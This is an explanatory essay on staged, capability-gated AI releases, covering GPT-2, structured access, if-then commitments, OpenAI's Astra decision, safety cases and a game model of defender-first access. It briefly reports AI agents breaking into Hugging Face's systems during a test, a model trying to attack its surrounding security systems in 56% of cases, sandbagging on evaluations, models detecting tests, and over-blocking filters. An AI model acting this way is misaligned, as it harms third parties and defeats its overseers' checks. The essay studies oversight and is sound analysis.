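# Releasing AI systems in stages: how capability gates affect accountability and speed

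## What staged, capability-gated release is

Staged release means making an AI system available in steps, or stages, each of which reaches more people or allows more uses than the one before. A stage may end in a gate, a decision point with a stated condition that the system must meet before it moves to the next stage. The release is capability-gated if the condition concerns what the system can do or how well its safeguards work.

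Many gates rest on a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards or bars release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two. A system has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, for example through biology or cyberattacks, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A system has "Critical" capability if it could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development as well. A system that crosses a threshold can therefore still be released, but its developer has to show more before the next stage.

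### The ladder of stages

A developer that used every available stage would go through six. The last is releasing the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help.

| Stage | Who can use the system | Can the developer take access back? |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The team building it, in sealed test environments | Yes |
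| Staff use | Employees, for practical work | Yes |
| Selected partners | Vetted outside organisations | Yes, unless they hold a copy |
| Paying users | Subscribers and software firms | Yes, at a commercial cost |
| General public | Anyone with an account | Yes, at a commercial cost |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the file and the hardware | No |

Few releases go through every stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups the stages into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each advance. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* that Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected organisations in April 2026, under the name Project Glasswing, and brought much the same capabilities to subscribers in June. Some people see the stages as steps towards openness. One interviewee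 in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed publishing research papers and the system's architecture first, then offering a hosted version, and releasing the weights only once people understood the safety questions better.

Developers sometimes withdraw access to a model when the release stage allows it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited staff use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access.

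But the developer can reverse only access. Closing an account doesn't recall what the user already produced, including any smaller model the user has trained on the system's answers. The weights may also leak even if the developer plans to keep them in-house. In 2022, Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Solaiman (2023) used this case in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* to show that a staged release needs protection against leaks.

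### GPT-2, 2019

The standard early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word and announced on 14 February 2019. It could continue almost any opening with coherent paragraphs, though often only after a few tries. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. It called this an experiment and conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that the field would have time for discussion.

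OpenAI began releasing GPT-2 in February 2019 without a planned series of stages. It adopted the phrase "staged release" in May, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of the company's earlier stance. OpenAI released versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. (Its early posts gave the three smaller figures as 117, 345 and 762 million.) Anyone could download the weights at each stage, so OpenAI could not reverse a release.

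OpenAI used the nine months to study three things, partly through four outside partners. It gave these partners early access to the larger models or a secure way to sample from them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports the results.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain studied how credible readers found GPT-2's text. In an early study that used hand-picked samples, 72% of readers in one group judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In the August post announcing the release of the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models. Kreps and McCain then stopped picking samples by hand. They had each of the three larger models write 300 continuations of the first sentence of a Times story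 about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and used a script to remove advertisements and similar stray text. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from smallest to largest. The difference between the top two was not statistically significant.

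OpenAI gave that small gap as a reason to release the largest model. The argument is reasonable, but it compares each model only with the one before. The bigger jump was from 355 to 774 million parameters, and the 774-million model had already been public since August when this survey measured that jump. A developer that reasons this way can eventually release a model far more capable than its first without any single step looking large.

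Detection was harder. A simple classifier distinguished GPT-2's unconstrained output from human writing with 88% accuracy for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. A better detector, built on another language model, reached about 95% on the largest. OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9%. To see why, suppose that 100 of a website's 10,000 posts are machine-written and that a detector errs 5% of the time on both kinds. It would catch 95 machine-written posts but also flag 495 genuine ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be genuine. Solaiman and colleagues also found that detectors trained on the smaller models' text did worse on text from the larger ones. This is a problem for staged release, which relies on learning from a small model before releasing a larger one.

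OpenAI's monitoring found very little evidence of misuse. It watched forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. People there discussed misuse, but most had a poor grasp of the technology, and OpenAI found no evidence that any of them had written code for it. The discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI admitted that this method could not detect states or sophisticated criminal groups, which it considered most likely to have both the means and the motive. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that the danger was real by retraining GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing. The retrained models produced ideologically consistent propaganda, which an existing detector mostly failed to label as fake.

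By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had published larger models. OpenAI still took its last step that month, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

GPT-2's release was only loosely gated. OpenAI listed the factors it weighed, including ease of use, the likelihood of replication and demand for beneficial uses, and said that a partner's findings or malicious use could change the plan. But it never named a result that would have stopped the next release.

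People still disagree about OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. At the time, some researchers saw it as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt. Jack Clark, who had worked on the release at OpenAI, later wrote an essay about it, which is discussed in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). He drew a comparison with financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen but hopeless at guessing when. By then, training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch cost about $20. In 2025 OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as an example of treating AI systems with caution "disproportionate to their apparent power". Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quoted and attacked that passage in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, the company's former policy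 lead and a co-author of the 2019 report, accused it of rewriting history.

### From larger models to wider access

GPT-2 was released in stages as a series of different models. Staged release now usually means giving a growing number of users access to one model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) supplied much of the reasoning behind this change.

Shevlane starts by treating a trained model as both a tool and a piece of information, a file that people can copy and inspect. A developer who shares the file has to decide how much to disclose, and Shevlane argues that no amount is right, because too little leaves the user unable to do anything and enough for useful work also allows harm. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needs to produce text. Users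 could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. Once a developer shares a file, people can also pass it on to others the developer never chose, and nobody can recall it.

A developer can instead let people use a model without giving them the model file, which Shevlane calls structured access. This requires controls on who may use the system and for what, as well as controls on modification and copying so that users can't remove the first set. An early example is GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, which approved users reached through an online programming interface (API). OpenAI allowed them to extract keywords from a passage, banned spam, and decided case by case whether they could generate social media posts. It could also watch for violations, block offenders and change the rules later. GPT-2's release had none of these controls,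 and Shevlane classes it as "selective disclosure".

Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report, placed release options on a gradient with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable, and fully open. Staged release is an odd fit in this list, since it is a way of moving through the other levels over time. Towards the open end, outsiders can study and audit a system more thoroughly, but the developer has less control over misuse. Solaiman also surveyed releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that large language models became more closed after GPT-2, especially those from big companies.

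The shift changed what a developer can learn between stages. With GPT-2, OpenAI had to infer the behaviour of a large model partly from a small one. When a developer widens access to one model, the early evidence is about the same system the public will get. That evidence is weaker on how people will use the system, because a few hundred vetted partners may behave nothing like several million strangers.

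A developer can vary three things from stage to stage: who has access, what the system may do, and how large a model it releases. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size, and Shevlane objects that a smaller model is worse at harmless work too. Anthropic's June 2026 launch varied the other two. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* that a small group of vetted partners got Mythos 5 and everyone else got Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model. Fable 5 routes many requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. Anthropic tuned the filters to block too much rather than too little, so the weaker model also answers some harmless questions.

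People can also have permission to use a system without being able to use it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, whose weights are free to download, required at least $200,000 worth of processors, not including servers. A hosted model with a simple chat window may reach far more people, including far more who would misuse it, than a model that anyone may download.

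### Accountability and efficiency

Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability narrowly enough that we can check whether it exists. People often use the word more loosely, to cover openness, good intentions and much else. In Bovens's definition, an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, such as a fine, a lost career or a veto. The consequences need not follow in every case, but they must be possible. Publishing information helps but isn't enough for accountability, because nobody in particular has to read it or act on it.

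By that standard, the clearest accountability in the GPT-2 release was that of the partners to OpenAI. According to Solaiman and colleagues' summary, the standard agreement required a partner to report every four weeks, submit manuscripts 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and obtain OpenAI's approval, which could be refused only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was "significantly limited". OpenAI explained itself at length to the public and testified in Congress, but its release plan gave no outside body the power to stop a stage.

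Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns conduct that has already happened, while a gate comes before the release. The concept still applies to gates when a developer has to justify a gate decision afterwards, or when the forum holds a veto over the next stage.

Efficiency here means how quickly a useful system reaches the people who could use it, weighed against the harm that waiting avoids. During the nine months of GPT-2's staged release, people were already building writing aids and code completion on the smaller versions, so they missed only what the largest model would have added. The harm avoided is hard to judge because nobody observed what would have happened without the delay. We would expect little visible misuse if staging worked, but also if the model was never very dangerous. Developers do acknowledge the delay. OpenAI said in November 2026 that its newer requirements slow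 its releases.

People disagree about who should decide when an AI system is released more widely, and who should get access first. Some would leave the decision to developers, because they know their systems best and can gate each stage on their own evidence. Others care mostly about the order of access, and would give defenders, such as the people who secure software and infrastructure, a head start over everyone else. A third group thinks no company should judge its own release and wants an outside body to decide. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), for instance, objects that structured access and the gradient both leave the developer in charge, and proposes that regulators run the tiers instead. Others think developers should release widely and early, because holding systems back concentrates power and keeps useful tools from the people who need them.

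## The view that developers should gate each stage on their own evidence

Developers control most of the gates today, and the first argument for keeping it that way is that they can learn things about a model that outsiders can't easily learn. A developer can test a model with its safeguards switched off, retrain it to bring out a skill that ordinary prompting misses, and check whether the answers to a test were in the training data. It can also start testing long before release, when nobody outside the company has the model. This matters because risks now emerge "earlier, during AI development itself", as the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). An inspector who first saw a model just before launch would be too late to catch those risks as they emerged.

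But the developer, who knows the most about a model, also gains the most from releasing it. Supporters of this view answer that a developer should write down its conditions for release before the model exists. A company with a finished model and a rival about to launch has a strong incentive to decide that the risk is acceptable. If it has already published what would count as too dangerous, it has to comply or change its mind in public. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) likewise argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a company that sets its risk limit in advance has less room for motivated reasoning later.

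### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky gave the clearest statement of this approach in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He had worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and had encouraged companies to adopt it. In an if-then commitment, a developer agrees that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay release, or development itself, until they are.

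Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make one, and very few of those would want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would remove that protection. Karnofsky therefore proposes as a "tripwire" the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the notes to the primer, this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and a substantial chance might mean more than 10%.

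Once a model crosses the tripwire, its developer may release it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also store the weights where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, since anyone with the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that can't meet both conditions shouldn't release the model or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs.

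Much of the commitment's appeal is that people who disagree about the future of AI can all sign it. Those who expect the capability next year get safeguards by then if they are right, while those who expect it never to arrive are agreeing to little more than a programme of tests. The commitment also gives a company a date to plan for. Anthropic reported that its security and misuse teams had to speed up hiring to have the required protections ready in time.

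Karnofsky thinks developers should control the gates only temporarily. In the Carnegie primer, he warns that voluntary promises are unlikely to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and concludes that governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves. The commitments are meant as prototypes that companies can test and correct before governments turn them into law. Karnofsky guessed that regulators might be able to start in about two years. That was roughly right, since in May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety framework, which it presented as an account of how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026).

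The approach works for a discrete catastrophe that a developer can describe beforehand and prevent, but it works poorly for harm that builds up through thousands of small incidents. In those cases, Karnofsky thinks it may be better to watch for trouble and react.

### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three things that the "if" in such a commitment could refer to. The three differ in how closely they track harm and how easy they are to measure.

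| Threshold | What it measures | How hard to measure | Best use, according to Koessler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Number of calculations used in training | Easy, and possible early on | Picking out models that need a closer look |
| Capability | What the model can do | Harder | Triggering extra safeguards |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Very hard | Helping to set the capability thresholds |

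Governments have used compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. But training compute only roughly predicts a model's capabilities, which in turn only roughly predict harm.

A risk threshold directly limits how likely a harm may be. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Both industries have decades of data on how their machines fail.

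AI developers lack such data. Suppose a company estimates that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of a biological attack by 0.1 percentage points, and that such an attack would kill 20,000 people on average. The expected toll is 20 deaths a year. If the true increase could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1 percentage point, the expected toll could range from 2 to 200, and a limit of 50 would not clearly allow or forbid the release. A company that wanted to release the model could also choose assumptions that produced the lower figure.

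Firms mostly use capability thresholds because they can test whether a model finds software flaws, but they can't test how many criminals will try to use it or how well hospitals will defend themselves. Koessler and colleagues accept this practice for now, but want companies to set the thresholds by first deciding how much risk is acceptable. A company would then trace the routes from a capability to harm, find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit without safeguards, and put the threshold there.

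In 2024 most companies seemed to skip the start of this procedure. They asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. A threshold set this way can be too strict, because attackers may lack access or society may have improved its defences. Thresholds in different fields may also unintentionally permit very different amounts of risk. Practice has since changed a little. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, though the framework's tiers still describe capabilities.

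### What a developer decides at a gate

A developer starts with a threat scenario, an account of who could do what with the model and how people would get hurt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a danger to meet five criteria before the company sets thresholds for it. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI qualified. OpenAI handles persuasion, which didn't qualify, through other policies. The 2026 governance framework has a much lower bar, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and also covers manipulation.

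The capability threshold comes next. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human guidance. (A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has used a series of AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. In the version Karnofsky quoted in 2024, one capability that required the third level was the ability to "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of that year defined Critical Capability Levels as "capability levels at which models may pose severe risks". At the time, Google DeepMind chose safeguards case by case rather than tying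 particular ones to each level. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their policies.

These descriptions leave a lot to whoever applies them, such as how many systems count as "many" and how much counts as "substantially". A developer needs tests to turn the words into a decision.

The ideal test of Karnofsky's tripwire would give novices a model and some basic equipment, ask them to make a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model, but nobody can run that test. Researchers can have people carry out the hardest steps with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. Most developers therefore use tests that are much easier to run, such as questions about biology. If a model does badly on questions that are easier than the real task, it probably can't do the task either.

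A model that fails an easy test is probably safe in that respect, but passing one doesn't show that it is dangerous. OpenAI says that some of its own evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't show that it has. As models improve, they pass all the easy tests, and the developer then has to run the expensive ones or assume that the model is dangerous.

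A model's failure on a capability test is weak evidence unless the testers tried hard to make it succeed. The model may do far better with another prompt, extra training or access to tools, so Karnofsky wants experienced researchers to spend significant time drawing out its best performance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of the three companies' policies, found that all of them included tests designed to do this. The companies typically ran tests during training, before release and after release. OpenAI also accounts for sandbagging, where a model underperforms in a test on purpose. Its testers have to find a method that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

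Developers can allow for the remaining uncertainty with a safety margin, acting when tests suggest that a model is near a threshold without waiting for proof that it has crossed it. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later get the model to do. It has also sometimes treated a model as over the threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed it.

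The threshold determines which safeguards the developer needs. If a model reaches OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity, the company must protect the weights against theft, have strong protections against misuse before it releases the model outside the company, and guard against the model's own misbehaviour before staff use it on a large scale. To check the protections against misuse, a company can have a "red team" try to get dangerous help out of the model. In Karnofsky's version, the red team certifies the protections only if it can't get that help.

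Someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is small enough. At OpenAI, staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI doesn't define that phrase with a number. Under the governance framework, the company must also write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. This is useful because the company then knows in advance when to reopen the decision. But two careful people could read the same reports and disagree, with no set limit to settle the matter. Koessler and colleagues' risk thresholds would provide one if anyone could estimate the risk well enough.

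The last step is for someone to sign off. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can approve or reject it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. According to the 2025 edition of *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors. Google DeepMind uses internal councils on safety and compliance.

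Zico Kolter, who chairs the board committee at OpenAI, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has pressed OpenAI's nonprofit to keep control of the company, cites this as limited evidence that the oversight works. The arrangements below the board are less settled. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company had moved its preparedness team's work into other teams. OpenAI denies having disbanded the team.

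### The Astra decision

OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold for the first time in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described two risks. Criminals or hostile states might use the model to attack well-defended systems, or the model might take harmful actions that nobody had asked for. The second was already a concern because in July OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

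A model meets the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model has to turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but the flaws were public, so it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built another set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far less text, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during the test.

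Security experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found new flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks. In one attack, opening a single web file let Astra's code escape the browser's protections and run commands on the computer. This evidence is much closer to the wording of the threshold than any benchmark score, though applying it to "many" critical systems still means generalising from a few.

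The safety margin worked as intended here. On 7 August OpenAI acted on preliminary results and expert opinion, which were all it had. It concluded 25 days later that Astra met the threshold.

It is not entirely clear what the framework required. For a model at the Critical level, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements, let other work continue, and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. That reading is defensible, because on 7 August OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was at the Critical level and was specifying the safeguards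 the rule required. A stricter reader would say that a company that can't rule out the Critical level should stop, as if the model had reached it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the new requirements. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Many Astra workloads were still on hold when the paper was published. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that teams would be unable to proceed until they met the requirements.

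By 1 September OpenAI had test results for the safeguards too. Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse the remaining one in twelve or so, which is why OpenAI adds separate filters, closer monitoring of risky accounts and later investigation. To check the model's own conduct, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face incident and gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of cases, while Astra did not try in any.

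OpenAI judged the remaining risk low enough for release, with the most advanced cybersecurity uses limited at first to a small group of testers. It also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Neither announcement names the people who made the decision. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

The case partly supports the view that developers should control the gate. OpenAI used its own tests to find the problem while the model was still in development, and it acted before the evidence was conclusive, at some disadvantage to itself. An outside body might have taken longer to notice the problem.

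It also exposes a weakness in the argument that relies on conditions fixed in advance. OpenAI had fixed the "if" long before Astra, but it had left most of the "then" blank, promising to stop until it worked out what a Critical model needed. So it wrote the standard while it had a valuable model waiting, and then judged that the model met it. The standard may well have been good, but OpenAI wrote it while exposed to the pressure that an if-then commitment is supposed to keep out of the decision.

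### Safety cases and the three-stage review

OpenAI concluded in August that it needed to go beyond its existing framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company considered its original framework, largely written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

Safety cases are part of the replacement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. Earlier, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

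A capability threshold lets a model advance unless tests suggest danger. A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must argue convincingly that the model should advance before it can. This helps with the problem of one-way tests, since the developer can't base its argument on having found nothing alarming. The developer must also show how its pieces of evidence fit together. For example, a refusal rate of 91.5% means little alone, but it may be enough if the developer can show that another safeguard catches most of what gets through.

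OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complications.

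Under the guidelines, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises them, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks, and should clean their training data with both AI agents and human reviewers. They should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate at which this blocks further progress. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what the model did, and have an alarm that automatically pauses a run. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not what a developer must show before staff or customers use the model.

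In November, OpenAI described the rest of the sequence, with safety reviews between research, staff use and outside release. The evidence it needs changes from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI doesn't assume that the model will behave well, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once staff begin using the model for practical work, it can reach far more. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's post, lists the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. Isolation offers less protection at that stage, because a fully isolated model would be of little use to staff. OpenAI therefore needs better evidence that the model behaves well, along with controls that stop it from leaking data or bypassing restrictions.

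The gate before staff use is an important addition because a policy built around public release would let a company use a dangerous model internally for months without a formal decision. But the reviewers are still OpenAI's own. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the judgements made at each stage, with the board committee overseeing them, so it is unclear how many decisions reach that level of review.

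### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Staff use matters most when a model can do much of the work of AI research. Even without outside users, the developer may then build the next model faster than it can learn to control it. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The conclusion was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

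OpenAI's threshold for the same danger shows why a company might not want to wait until it observes it. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. At that pace, three months bring 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate, so a company that relied on this measure alone would respond more than a year's worth of progress too late. OpenAI also has a leading indicator, a research agent better than any human scientist, but that would be a late warning too. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company maintained in September 2026 that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening.

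A forecast gives the developer time to prepare, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. A researcher with access to Astra could rerun the browser test to see whether the attack worked, but nobody can yet test Anthropic's expectation about models it hasn't built. Much of the evidence behind that expectation, such as how quickly research is going inside the company, is also what a developer is least willing to show a competitor. The main reason for letting the developer decide when to move to the next stage is that it knows more than outsiders do, but here that advantage also makes its judgement hardest to check.

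## Giving defenders a model before the public

A capability gate usually ends in a decision to release a model or withhold it, which is a hard choice when the same skill serves attackers and defenders. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software could help either the bank or a thief. Releasing it to everyone helps both, while withholding it leaves the bank unaware of the flaw. A third option is to release the model to defenders first. Its supporters think the order of access matters more than whether to release the model, and that the developer's main decision is how long everyone else waits.

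OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) proposes to equip trusted defenders before attackers use AI at scale. Anthropic, the other leading American developer, gives the same reason for its own cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing, which is the largest trial of the idea so far.

Software security already had a custom of telling defenders first. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately and publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch (a corrected version of the code) if one comes sooner. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, maintainers can fix it before somebody else finds it, and attackers need time to work out the flaw from the patch. AI makes all three conditions less likely to hold. Two people using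 the same model can independently find the same flaw, and the time needed to turn a patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

Defenders also have more to do than attackers, even when a better model speeds up both. Both have to find the flaw. The attacker then has to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, while the defender has to write a patch, test that it doesn't break anything else, ship it, and wait for people to install it.

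### The release game

Landolt and colleagues model the developer's choice as a game with three players. The developer moves first and picks a window W, the number of rounds the attacker has to wait for the new model. Each round is about a week. During the window, the defender has the new model and the attacker has the previous one. If W is zero, both get the new model at once. The developer can also withhold it from both for the whole game, which lasts 48 rounds.

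The defender and the attacker then race, each attempting one step on one flaw per round. The chance of success depends on the step and on which AI model the player has. An attacker with a working exploit can use it every round, doing one unit of damage each time until the patch ships. After that, about another ninth of users install the patch each week, so the damage per round falls to zero over nine weeks. Landolt and colleagues based that pace on an industry average of 63 days to fix a known flaw.

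The developer's payoff is:

payoff = defender welfare − (delay cost per round × rounds withheld)

Defender welfare is the negative of the expected damage, minus a small penalty for each step the defender attempts. For each possible window, Landolt and colleagues work backwards from the last round to find how the race goes if both sides play as well as they can. The best window is the one with the highest defender welfare.

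### One flaw, worked through

The benefit is easiest to see with a single flaw, leaving out the attacker's option of working backwards from a patch. A step that succeeds with probability *p* in each round takes 1/*p* rounds on average. These are the probabilities that Landolt and colleagues use for two of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.6 and its more capable successor Mythos Preview:

| Step | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
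|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 week-long rounds, to produce an exploit. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37, plus one round to ship the patch, or about 10.2 rounds. The attacker therefore has an exploit about three weeks before the patch is available. If the defender has Mythos Preview but the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the attacker needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or about 11.7 rounds, and the patch comes out about a week and a half before the exploit.

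Withholding Mythos Preview from everyone would not have the same effect as giving it to defenders first. If both sides use Opus 4.6, the defender needs about 13.2 rounds and the attacker still wins by 1.5 rounds. If both use Mythos Preview, the attacker's lead roughly doubles to 3.1 rounds, largely because the new model improved most at writing exploits.

Shipping a patch first still leaves the defender exposed, because only about one user in six has installed it by the time the attacker with the older model is ready. Still, if every step took its average time, the attacker would do about 7.6 units of damage under a public release and 3.1 against a defender with the head start. Most of that reduction comes from the weeks when there would otherwise be no patch. The gain is smaller in the full game, about 2.2 units for one flaw, because the game includes chance, attackers who study the patch,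 and a window that eventually closes.

### What the game found, and how far to trust it

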